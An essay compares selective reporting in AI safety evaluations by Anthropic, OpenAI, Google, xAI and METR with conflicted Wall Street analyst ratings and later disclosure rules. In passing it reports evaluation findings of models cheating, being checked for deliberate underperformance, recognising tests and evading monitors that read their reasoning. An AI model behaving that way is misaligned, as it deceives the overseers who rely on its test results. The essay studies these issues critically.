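In 2025, AI companies released some models before publishing a system card, and others without ever publishing one. The Future of Life Institute found no system card for Grok 3, and xAI reported no safety evaluations in its announcement of the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a system card in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March but didn't publish a system card until April. It called the release a preview, and planned to publish a detailed technical report when the whole series became generally available.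 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

None of this shows that a bad result caused a delay. Google's and OpenAI's explanations may be right, but each relies on a label the company chose. If calling a model a "preview" lets a company delay the report, the model can be in use for months before anyone outside the company sees the full results.

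The situation in 2026 is better, at least formally. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card two days after confirming its Critical rating for cybersecurity. California's SB 53 would probably make another launch like Grok 3's illegal, although a company could still argue that a smaller model falls outside the law.

Outside evaluators can be selective too. METR openly described the terms of its spring 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It let any company leave silently, and it let them remove or anonymise non-public information. It told readers about a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it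 tried to avoid drawing attention to comparisons between companies.

An evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend. But METR also said that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgment calls, including how hard it resisted redactions. So the published report is probably a little more favorable to the four companies than METR's private view of them. However, METR said the redacted material wasn't important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

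### How developers describe their results

Critics of the 2025 system cards complained that developers reported impressive scores and then called the model safe without explaining why. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and had done so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was nearly saturated. OpenAI didn't say what further result would have shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

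Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but that the smaller Sonnet 4 did not. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet was weaker than Opus, but that doesn't prove Sonnet was weak enough to be safe. Anthropic had said of an earlier model that one set of laboratory tests had become too easy to rule out danger. It used the same tests for Claude 4 and reported that the models were below the threshold, but didn't repeat the warning.

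These conclusions are defensible. Answering questions about viruses better than a virologist falls far short of making a weapon, and a developer may sensibly think its tests are too easy. But it should then say so and identify the evidence it is relying on instead.

Vague thresholds make it hard to prove that a description is biased, because there is no right answer to compare it with. Stelling and colleagues found that 8 of the 12 developers scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the levels of ability that would worry them. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift would count. OpenAI gave one of the few definite thresholds, for AI self-improvement. A model would cross it by producing a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. Readers can tell whether OpenAI has respected that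 threshold, even if they disagree with it.

An Anthropic risk report from February 2026 contained a clear case of misreporting. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. In May, METR published a review of the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, so it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

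METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because later tests had shown that the model couldn't do the research. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. A single miscounted answer is forgivable, but a team has little reason to look for such mistakes when the total is already reassuring.

Mowshowitz sees a subtler problem in the August report. He thinks Anthropic accepted versions of several objections and then kept its conclusions as if it hadn't. This is one commentator's reading, and a company can reasonably decide that an objection it accepts isn't serious enough to change its conclusions.

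### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most direct way to look for skew is to compare what a company tells the public with what it writes in private. Eliot Spitzer caught Merrill Lynch this way. In AI, the best example so far concerns how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster. It did not yet believe that the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

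METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From other figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that calling this "roughly two" would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

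METR seems right about the wording. The public statement was true as a best guess, and Anthropic had an honest reason to lean towards the lower side. But "not yet by a factor of 2" fits a speed-up of 1.3 as well as 1.97, and readers could not tell that the company thought it might already have passed 2. This case is closer to the small change in the GoTo.com forecast than to Merrill's emails, in which the private opinion flatly contradicted the published one.

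The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of ability. METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR's own assessment, published the same day, didn't settle the matter. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times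 when it included other companies' models. METR also measured how fast the models improve, whereas Anthropic's "factor of 2" is about how fast its staff do research. The two should be related, but METR's estimate can't show that Anthropic's was wrong.

Unreleased models caused a different kind of skew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), points out that adding the internal models to the graph defeats an argument that could be made from public models alone, that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The estimated speed-up in progress also rises, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic can create this kind of gap without misstating anything, by releasing only some of its models.

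Some of this information was already public. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found the November result surprising.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but most of the evidence behind them is still private. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. It also warned that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. If so, the redactions make an alarming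 public conclusion look less well supported than it is.

The UK House of Commons committee on business and science has tried to see the redacted material. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. But she said it couldn't give the committee the full report or the missing information, because the information was commercially very sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

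The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne argues that a good reason for keeping something from competitors isn't a reason for keeping it from a committee that would not publish it. This seems right unless Anthropic thinks the committee would leak, which White doesn't say in the letter. Ding's model supports the same distinction.

Anthropic looks worse here than companies that have shown outsiders much less. Suppose two developers each get one claim in ten wrong, and outsiders can check 50 claims from the first and none from the second. On average, outsiders would find five errors at the first developer and none at the second. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of private and public wording for OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

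The little evidence on OpenAI is fairly favourable. Before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR gave the company a checklist of questions about its testing. The answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities weren't misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also had an AI system read through GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The same check caught many cases of the model cheating. That autumn, METR (2025) did another assessment for OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These exercises dealt with the risk of losing control of a model, so they provide little evidence about OpenAI's biology results, and the checklist depended on OpenAI answering truthfully.

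METR says on its website that it has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But it avoided comparisons in the four-company pilot, so the public can't tell which of those companies would have looked worst.

### Bad news that developers published

Developers do publish results they presumably didn't want. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. This disclosure led to a worse retroactive rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A commentary from a security perspective, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes this last change as "quiet", so perhaps Anthropic could have made it more prominent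 in the 186-page report.

The classifier gap is probably the best evidence against the idea that developers hide everything embarrassing. A high hacking score may attract customers, but news that a model's safety filter had a gap for most of a year would not. Outsiders also seem unlikely to have discovered the gap.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, also reported some unwelcome results. The model showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make OpenAI's other safety results less trustworthy, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The company could have left them out, and few readers would have noticed. Its Critical rating for the same model's cyber abilities is weaker evidence of candour, because the company also benefits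 from advertising those abilities.

Outside review has also sometimes improved the public record. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a changed version on 3 March, and METR expected the public report to follow. METR published its reviews of both versions and an appendix explaining how the reviews differed. In November, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold, although Anthropic had a broad right to redact non-public information.

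The examples above suggest that developers don't hide every bad result, but they may still hide some. A developer that wants readers to believe its good results has a reason to publish a few bad ones, and it will naturally choose the least damaging. No developer had to cancel a release because of the results described above.

### The unknown number of tests

Measuring selective publication requires knowing how many results exist, including unpublished ones. Suppose a developer publishes 12 test results, 3 of them alarming. If it ran only those 12 tests, the record is complete and 25% of the results are alarming. If it ran 16 and withheld 4 alarming results, the true figure is 7 out of 16, or 44%. The system card would be the same in both cases, so it would get the same score on STREAM or any other checklist.

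Medical researchers can count missing trial results because a public register lists the trials, but there is no such list for AI evaluations. Reed and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute measure how much developers say about the tests they mention, and Stelling and colleagues measure what developers promise. None of them estimates how many results are missing.

It isn't obvious what to count. A developer that runs 10 tests on six snapshots of a model, with and without safeguards, has 120 results. It may reasonably publish only 20 of them, since few readers would want all 120. The omission is harmless if the other 100 results are similar, but the 20 could be very misleading if the developer chose the snapshot with the lowest scores.

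Statisticians have ways of detecting missing results from the published ones alone. For instance, they look for a suspicious number of findings that only just pass the usual test of significance. The equivalent for AI evaluations would be scores that bunch just under a danger threshold, but there is too little data for bunching to show up, even if developers were hiding results quite often. Only a handful of companies publish detailed scores, most thresholds are not numerical, and developers replace their tests every few models.

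## How conflicts biased analysts, and whether investors noticed

Economists who study stock analysts can see which companies an analyst rates and which ones nobody rates, because stock exchanges publish the name of every listed company. AI evaluations have no such list. Economists can also tell which analysts had a conflict of interest, because banks put their names on the share issues they manage. Studies of the 1990s found that analysts' ratings of their banks' clients were clearly biased, that their earnings forecasts were much less biased, and that analysts often published nothing about weak companies. Economists disagree more about whether investors were fooled.

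### Ratings of newly listed companies

The conflict is probably strongest when a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO). The bank that leads the sale, called the lead underwriter, usually publishes research on the company afterwards, and the company expects that research to be favorable. In surveys from the 1990s, about 75% of executives at companies going public said the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing an underwriter. Analysts who helped bring in deals could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of other analysts.

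*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 IPOs from 1990 and 1991. It used the ratings that brokers sent to First Call, a research service for professional investors, during each company's first year on the market. Of 214 new "buy" recommendations, 112 came from the lead underwriter's own analyst and 102 from analysts at other firms. The underwriter had examined the company closely before selling its shares, which could have helped its analyst pick better stocks. The table uses the paper's figures to compare each group's stocks with companies of similar size.

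| Average return compared with similar-sized companies | Recommended by the lead underwriter's analyst | Recommended by other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Three months from it | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| One year from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

One year after the recommendations, the stocks that underwriters' analysts had picked were 18.4 percentage points behind those picked by other analysts. In the month before the recommendations, 60% of the underwriters' picks had been falling, compared with 34% of the others. Underwriters' analysts seem to have recommended clients' stocks when the share price needed support.

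The gap looks smaller if one counts stocks instead of averaging their returns. In the year after the recommendation, 41% of the underwriters' picks beat similar companies, compared with 51% of the other picks. Michaely and Womack also report a much larger difference over two years. The typical (median) company recommended only by its own underwriter fell 52% behind the market, while the typical company recommended only by outsiders finished 23% ahead. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because a stock that rises in its first few months attracts outside analysts, and that earlier rise then counts in their favour. The table avoids this problem by measuring returns from the date of the recommendation.

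### Ratings of established companies

Public companies sometimes issue more shares, which is called a seasoned offering. In *Underwriting relationships, analysts’ earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, Lin and McNichols (1998) examined 2,400 of these offerings from 1989 to 1994. They matched the lead underwriter's last rating before each offering with one that an unaffiliated analyst had given the same company within 60 days.

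In the 436 pairs, 80% of the lead underwriters' ratings were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 61% of the unaffiliated ratings. Only 0.7% of the lead underwriters' ratings were some form of "sell", compared with 5.8% of the unaffiliated ratings.

The earnings forecasts, by contrast, were nearly the same for both groups. Lead underwriters' analysts predicted current-year earnings equal to 7.04% of the share price, and unaffiliated analysts predicted 7.09%. Forecasts for the following year were also close. Lead underwriters' analysts were slightly more optimistic about growth over five years, predicting 21.3% a year against 20.7%.

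So the analysts mostly agreed on earnings forecasts, which the company's results would soon confirm or disprove, and differed on ratings, which were harder to prove wrong. Lin and McNichols suggest that an inflated rating is harder to detect than an inflated forecast because analysts often don't say how soon a "buy" should pay off or how well. They also offer an innocent explanation, that companies choose banks that are optimistic about their long-term prospects, which would affect ratings more than forecasts of the current year's earnings.

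Lin and McNichols found no significant difference in how the two groups' recommendations performed, which seems to contradict Michaely and Womack. Part of the reason may be that established companies have a track record and more analysts watching them, so there is less room to mislead. The studies also measured performance over different periods. Michaely and Womack followed each stock for a year, whatever the analyst did next, while Lin and McNichols stopped counting when the analyst changed the rating, left the firm or dropped the company. Stopping early is fairer to an analyst who changes course in time, but it also leaves out the losses when an analyst quietly drops a stock just before it collapses.

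### What analysts left unsaid

Analysts often dropped stocks. Lin and McNichols tracked 2,721 "strong buy" ratings, from both affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, in the year after a company issued shares. Only 23 turned into "sell" or "strong sell", while 502 ended because the analyst stopped covering the company, at least for a time. Some of those analysts surely had ordinary reasons, such as too much work. Still, a client waiting for a "sell" rating would usually not have received one.

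The main study of this habit is McNichols and O'Brien's *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (1997), which examined 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms and 3,774 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). Analysts tended to start covering a company when their information about it was favourable and to stop when it was unfavourable, so their last published report rarely contained the bad news. The companies' profits were consistent with this pattern. Return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' investment) was higher at companies that analysts had just added than at those they already covered, lower at companies they dropped, and lowest at companies that none of them covered.

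Analysts were also slower to report bad news about the companies they kept covering. The median time between upgrades was 98 days, compared with 127 days between downgrades. McNichols thought that some analysts withheld a bad sign, hoping the next one would be better, while others waited for somebody else to announce it.

When pessimistic analysts choose not to publish, investors can be misled even if every analyst is honest. This is the closest parallel in stock research to the selective publication of AI evaluations. Suppose five analysts study a company and expect its shares to return 20%, 10%, 0%, −10% and −20% over the next year. Their average forecast is zero. If the two pessimists don't publish, the average published forecast is 10%.

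Conflicts of interest were only one reason for the silence. Any investor can buy a stock, but usually only those who already own it will want to sell, so good news brings a broker more trades. Analysts also depend on a company's managers for information. Banking business gave them a further reason to stay silent. Michaely and Womack quote a Morgan Stanley memo, reported in 1992, that set a firm-wide policy of withholding criticism of clients, without requiring praise: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

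Lin and McNichols checked whether affiliated analysts were especially likely to avoid weak companies. They found that unaffiliated analysts rated the companies that affiliated analysts had skipped no worse than the companies that affiliated analysts had covered. This is probably because a company that has just paid a bank to sell its shares expects the bank's analyst to write about it. Affiliated analysts therefore had more reason to inflate their ratings, since they often couldn't ignore a stock they disliked, as unaffiliated analysts could.

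An analyst's silence about a company can be informative to someone who knows how to interpret it. Lee and So (2016), in *Uncovering Expected Returns*, assume that analysts with limited time strongly prefer to cover companies that perform well, and infer analysts' expectations from which companies they cover. Grossman reasons in much the same way about the seller who won't say how many apples are in the box. Lee and So's method requires data on thousands of companies, which a broker's ordinary customer in 1995 was unlikely to have.

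### Deliberate bias or honest optimism

A generous rating from a company's own bank doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest. If several banks compete to sell a company's shares, the company will tend to choose one that thinks well of it, and the bank's analyst may sincerely go on thinking so. Banks also choose which deals to take. An analyst at Salomon, another Wall Street bank, told a reporter in 1997 of having turned down two deals for every one the bank had done. Analysts may also grow attached to a company after months of preparing its share sale. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that honest optimism would be unlikely to produce.

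Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of stocks it had brought to market with its recommendations of other stocks. At 12 of the 14 large underwriters, the other stocks did better. If the two kinds of recommendation were equally good, there would be only about a 0.6% chance of seeing this pattern at 12 or more banks. Since the comparison was within each bank, the underwriters' analysts weren't simply worse at their jobs. They might still have sincerely believed in the companies their banks had brought to market, so Michaely and Womack described their findings to 31 investment professionals and asked which explanation was more convincing. Of the 26 who answered, 23 chose a strategic conflict of interest over honest optimism, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The opinions of 26 people are weak evidence about the analysts' motives, although the bankers had no obvious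 reason to incriminate their own profession.

Lin and McNichols compared how share prices reacted to ratings from lead underwriters and from unaffiliated analysts. If companies simply chose the most optimistic bank, investors should discount all of that bank's ratings, but in the first year after an offering they discounted only its "hold" ratings. Prices reacted about equally to a "buy" from either group. They fell by about 2.8% around a lead underwriter's "hold", compared with about 0.7% around an unaffiliated "hold" and about 0.9% around an unaffiliated "sell". Investors evidently believed that affiliated analysts wrote "hold" when they meant "sell", which seems more like tact towards a client than sincere enthusiasm.

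Another way to test for bias is to measure how long analysts take to downgrade a stock. A company may choose the bank that likes it best, but it has no innocent reason to choose one whose analysts are slow to pass on bad news. *Bias in Affiliated Sell Side Analyst Recommendations* (Carapeto and Gietzmann, 2006) describes a 2005 study by O'Brien, McNichols and Lin of American companies that had issued shares between 1994 and 2001. Affiliated analysts were slower to report bad news and quicker to report good news. Carapeto and Gietzmann found the same in Britain, where every listed company must have a permanent adviser on its dealings with the stock market, usually one tied to an investment bank. The test works well even if companies choose optimistic banks, but less well if analysts are stubborn, since an analyst who sincerely likes a stock will also be slow to downgrade it.

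Analysts publish ratings and earnings forecasts at the same time, which gives researchers another way to check whether their optimism is sincere. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) reason that an analyst who is truly too optimistic should be too optimistic in both. An analyst who wants to attract buyers has more reason to inflate the rating than the forecast, because small traders follow recommendations but not forecasts. The figures from Lin and McNichols fit the second explanation, with generous ratings next to ordinary forecasts for the current year.

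The most convincing evidence comes from company takeovers. Kolasinski and Kothari (2008), in *Investment Banking and Analyst Objectivity*, studied analysts whose banks advised the buyer or the target. Analysts at the buyer's bank upgraded the buyer's shares around the deal, even when the buyer paid entirely in cash and so had little reason to choose a bank whose analysts liked its shares.

The analysts at the target's bank provide more revealing evidence. In some takeovers, the target's owners receive shares in the buyer at a ratio the two companies agree in advance. Suppose the buyer's shares trade at $50 and the companies agree that each target share is worth $25. If praise lifts the buyer's price to $55 before the ratio is set, the target's owners lose out, because they get about 0.45 of a buyer share for each of their own instead of half a share. If the same praise comes after the ratio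 is fixed at one half, the value of what they will receive for each share rises from $25 to $27.50. Kolasinski and Kothari found that these analysts published optimistic reports about the buyer after the ratio was set, but not before. That timing helped the bank's client and is hard to explain if the reports were honest opinions.

Some of the optimism may not have been deliberate. Even three years before an offering, the future lead underwriter's analysts rated the company more highly than other analysts did. This is early for a sales campaign, although a bank may court a customer for years. Optimistic ratings may also have done little to win business. In a sample of more than 7,000 share issues, Lin and McNichols found that the lead underwriter kept that role in 65% of the company's later issues, so existing relationships decided much of the competition. Research on underwriting in the 1990s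 found no evidence that more aggressive ratings helped banks win work, after controlling for the reputations of the bank and its analysts. Even if lowering their standards gained them little, some analysts could still have done it deliberately, because people respond to what they think their bosses and clients want.

A more unusual defence is that the conflict was useful. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that a company with good private news can't safely put it in its official sales document, because American law makes the company liable for errors there. A favourable report from its bank's analyst could convey the news instead, which would benefit investors. This is possible, but then the stocks that underwriters' analysts recommended should have done at least as well as those other analysts recommended, and among the IPOs of 1990 and 1991 they did much worse.

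### Whether investors corrected for the bias

An investor who knows that a rating is inflated can discount it. Investors in new companies may have done this to some extent. Prices rose by 2.7% around a "buy" from the lead underwriter and by 4.4% around one from another analyst. Discounting would produce a difference in this direction, but the 1.7 points could be due to chance, and they were less than a tenth of the 18.4-point gap between the two groups a year later.

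Madureira reached a similar conclusion for 1995 to 2002. Underwriting business raised the odds of an optimistic rating by 50%, other things being equal. For example, this would raise an analyst's share of optimistic ratings from 60% to about 69%. Investors discounted optimistic ratings from conflicted firms, but not enough.

Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, found more reassuring evidence that investors allowed for analysts' conflicts. Most earlier studies had compared analysts whose banks already had underwriting business with a company to analysts whose banks had none. To capture the hope of future business as well, Agrawal and Chen measured the share of revenue each analyst's firm earned from investment banking of all kinds. Firms that depended more on banking did give more generous ratings, but prices and trading volumes reacted in ways that suggested the market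 discounted their opinions properly, even during the boom of the late 1990s. Stocks also did no worse in the year after a rating change when the analyst's firm had a larger conflict.

Market prices mostly reflect the opinions of people with a lot of money, and small investors may have been more trusting. In 2007, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large traders treated each rating as about a step lower than it was. They bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small traders took the ratings literally, buying after a "buy" or a "strong buy" and doing nothing after a "hold".

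Agrawal and Chen could therefore be right about prices even if many small investors were naive. When prices are right, careful investors partly protect careless ones. Someone who believes an inflated "buy" may end up with a dull stock, but other investors' suspicion has already lowered its price. This protection seems to have been weakest for new companies, perhaps because few outside analysts followed them. System cards have no equivalent of a share price, so an expert's doubts about a biology result don't protect readers who believe it.

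### A record that changed

All of these studies rely on somebody having kept the old ratings. Hundreds of academic papers have used a database called I/B/E/S, then owned by the data company Thomson Financial. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of its recommendations that researchers had downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Past records should have been identical in every copy, but between 1.6% and 21.7% differed. In total, 15,828 ratings had changed, 131,413 records had disappeared, 74,214 new ones had appeared, and 23,838 had lost the analyst's name.

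Thomson gave a mostly clerical explanation for the changes, although they look at first like a cover-up. They were especially common among bold ratings, which differed sharply from what other analysts thought. In the copies from 2000 and 2001, ratings from the banks in the Global Settlement were also more likely to change than others. In Thomson's account, the problem lay in a table that translated each broker's own phrases, such as "market perform", into a score from 1 to 5. If a broker began to write "mkt. performer", a clerk might type this over the old entry, and every past "market perform" from that broker would vanish from the next copy. One broker lost 1,716 ratings this way in September 2001, and Thomson restored them 14 months later, apparently without telling subscribers.

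Some of the changes were deliberate. When brokers simplified their rating scales, some asked Thomson to convert their old ratings too, and Thomson agreed. According to Thomson, most of the altered ratings resulted from these requests. A few brokers also had their records removed, although in those cases Thomson notified its clients. The brokers may only have wanted a consistent series, but anyone who later checked their record would have found ratings that investors hadn't seen at the time.

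The changes affected research results but did not overturn them. In the 2004 copy, for instance, shares rose by an average of 2.3% in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.0% in a corrected version from 2007. *Analysts’ annual earnings forecasts and changes to the I/B/E/S database* reports a similar problem with earnings forecasts. Analysts looked more accurate and less biased in the 2015 version than in the 2009 version, even though both covered the same period.

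The two main studies of biased ratings didn't use the unstable part of this database. Lin and McNichols took their ratings from another supplier. Michaely and Womack used First Call, checked part of it against a separate archive, and found only five recommendations missing from First Call.

Ljungqvist and colleagues also had to be careful about motives. They withdrew their first draft after Thomson supplied new information, according to WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data*. They found the changes only because people had kept old copies. Keeping old copies of system cards would likewise let people find changes that developers make after publication.

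### Why the bias was measurable

Most of this research depended on having several analysts rate the same company on roughly the same scale. A reader who sees only one analyst's "strong buy" can't tell whether the company is excellent or the analyst is biased. If the company's own bank says "strong buy" and three other analysts say "hold", the reader has good reason to be suspicious. Even on Wall Street, such comparisons were often impossible. Lin and McNichols began with 2,400 share issues but could compare the lead underwriter's rating with an unaffiliated one for only 436. Michaely and Womack found no recommendation for 191 of their 391 companies, mostly the smallest ones.

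Researchers could also find out quickly which analysts had been right, because companies report their earnings every year and share prices change every day. This may even have kept analysts honest, since affiliated and unaffiliated analysts agreed in their forecasts of the current year's earnings and differed most over advice with no deadline.

AI evaluations rarely offer comparable results from different testers or later outcomes to check them against. Usually only the developer tests its model, and if an outsider tests it too, the questions or tools may differ, as they did when SecureBio gave OpenAI's models a harder version of the virology test. There is also no set date for checking a developer's claim that its model can't give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. If years pass without an attack, that could be because the developer was right or because nobody tried.

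## What changed when analysts had to disclose more

From October 2000 to early 2003, American regulators tried to correct the bias in stock research partly by requiring more disclosure from the companies that analysts cover, the firms that employ analysts, and analysts themselves. By mid-2003 ratings were far less generous, and earnings forecasts soon lost most of their bias. It is hard to say how much of this was due to disclosure, because regulators also introduced rules separating research from banking, and share prices fell sharply, at about the same time.

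### What the rules required

Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure) took effect on 23 October 2000. Until then, company managers could brief favoured analysts in private, and an analyst who criticised the company risked losing the next briefing. The regulation requires companies to give important information to everyone at the same time (Hovakimian and Saenyasiri, 2010, *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*). Although it placed no duty on analysts, it gave them less reason to flatter managers because they no longer had private briefings to lose.

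In 2002, the New York Stock Exchange and the NASD, then the securities industry's self-regulatory body, imposed the duties on analysts' employers. Firms already had to disclose some conflicts, but the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes* (2002) describes large gaps. The Exchange let a firm say that it or its employees "may own" options on a stock, which left readers unsure whether they did. Neither body applied its rules to analysts who recommended stocks on television.

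Under the new rules, a research report had to say whether the bank had managed a share issue for the company or earned investment banking fees from it in the past 12 months. It also had to say whether the bank expected to receive or meant to seek such fees in the next three months, and whether the analyst's pay depended partly on banking revenue. The NASD's version let a bank leave out its past or expected fees if disclosing them would reveal confidential information about a specific future deal, according to FINRA's *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports*. (FINRA is the NASD's successor and has since replaced the rule.) A deal the bank is about to win probably puts more pressure on its analyst than any other, and readers might not be told about it.

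The rules also required firms to define each rating according to its plain meaning, so "hold" could no longer stand for "sell". Every report with a rating had to show what percentage of the firm's rated companies would count as buy, hold and sell, and what percentage of each group were recent banking clients.

Readers can use these percentages to compare a bank's ratings of its clients with its ratings of other companies. Suppose a bank rates 70% of the companies it covers buy, 28% hold and 2% sell, and its clients make up 30% of the buys, 10% of the holds and none of the sells. Clients rated buy are then 21% of all the companies and clients rated hold are 2.8%, so 88% of clients have a buy rating, compared with 64% of the other companies. The bank may have chosen promising clients, but readers now know to ask about the gap.

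The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (Regulation AC), adopted in February 2003, requires analysts to certify in every report that it accurately reflects their personal views. It addresses the kind of gap between private and published opinions that Henry Blodget's emails revealed. Enforcing it requires a record of what the analyst thought in private. *SEC Sanctions Research Analyst for Reg AC Certification Violation* (Lofchie) describes an analyst who kept a published "buy" rating while saying privately that the company deserved a downgrade. The analyst wanted to stay on good terms with the company's managers, and was fined $100,000 and suspended for a year. That case came 13 years after the regulation, and the writer who covered it for Compliance Week could find no earlier mention of Regulation AC on the publication's site. Such cases seem to be rare, more likely because investigators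 seldom see analysts' private messages than because analysts all became sincere.

The duties addressed different kinds of selection:

| Duty | Behaviour it was meant to counter |
|---|---|
| Companies inform everyone at once | Flattering reports written to keep access to managers |
| Firms publish their shares of buys, holds and sells | Hardly ever issuing a negative rating |
| Firms define ratings in plain words | Hiding bad news behind a mild label |
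| Firms disclose their banking ties | Inflating ratings to win or keep a client |
| Firms publish a final report when they drop a company | Going quiet instead of downgrading |
| Analysts certify their views | Publishing opinions they don't hold |

### Fewer buys and more sells

*Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Trueman and colleagues, 2006) found that the percentage of buy ratings rose substantially from 1996 to 2000 and then fell steadily. The figures below come from an earlier University of Michigan report on the research, *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). The research covered 438,000 recommendations from 463 banks and brokers.

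| Date | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, around 2000 | 74% | 2% |
| Middle of 2002 | 60% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 14% |
| June 2003 | 42% | 17% |

The share of buy recommendations fell by 32 percentage points in all. Fifteen of those points came in the six months when the duty to publish the percentages took effect, but 14 came earlier, before the duty applied. Barber and colleagues attribute the fall "at least in part" to the rule, which seems about right.

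The dates strengthen the case for the rule. Most of the 2002 rules took effect on 9 July, but firms didn't have to publish their percentages until 9 September. Madureira looked at eight large banks that adopted new rating systems that year. Five switched in September, including four on the day before the deadline. Just before switching, each of the eight banks gave a negative rating to less than 2% of its stocks. Immediately afterwards, all but one gave negative ratings to about 20% or more. Most of the other rules had already been in effect for two months, so the banks were probably reacting to having to publish their percentages.

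But a bank can improve its percentages without changing its view of any company. The new systems had three grades instead of four or five, and seven of the eight banks now compared each stock with others in its industry. An analyst who expects every airline's shares to rise can still rate the one expected to rise least "underperform", which is much easier to write than "sell". The new benchmark also let a bank downgrade much of its list without admitting that the old ratings had been wrong. One bank told readers that its old and new systems were "not directly comparable".

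The prices of stocks with new negative ratings did not move significantly in the days around the switch at any of the eight banks. Either investors had long treated the old hold ratings as sells, or they thought the banks were filling a quota.

The banks also stopped covering an average of 12% of their stocks when they switched. Madureira found that the choice depended on a company's size and past performance, not its prospects, even though analysts tend to drop weak companies. The banks suddenly needed some sell ratings, so they had little reason to drop their weakest stocks.

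### How much the ratings told investors

Ratings can become more balanced without becoming more useful. In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that ratings as a whole were less informative after the reforms. They found that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative. Economists usually judge how informative a rating is by how far the share price moves when it comes out.

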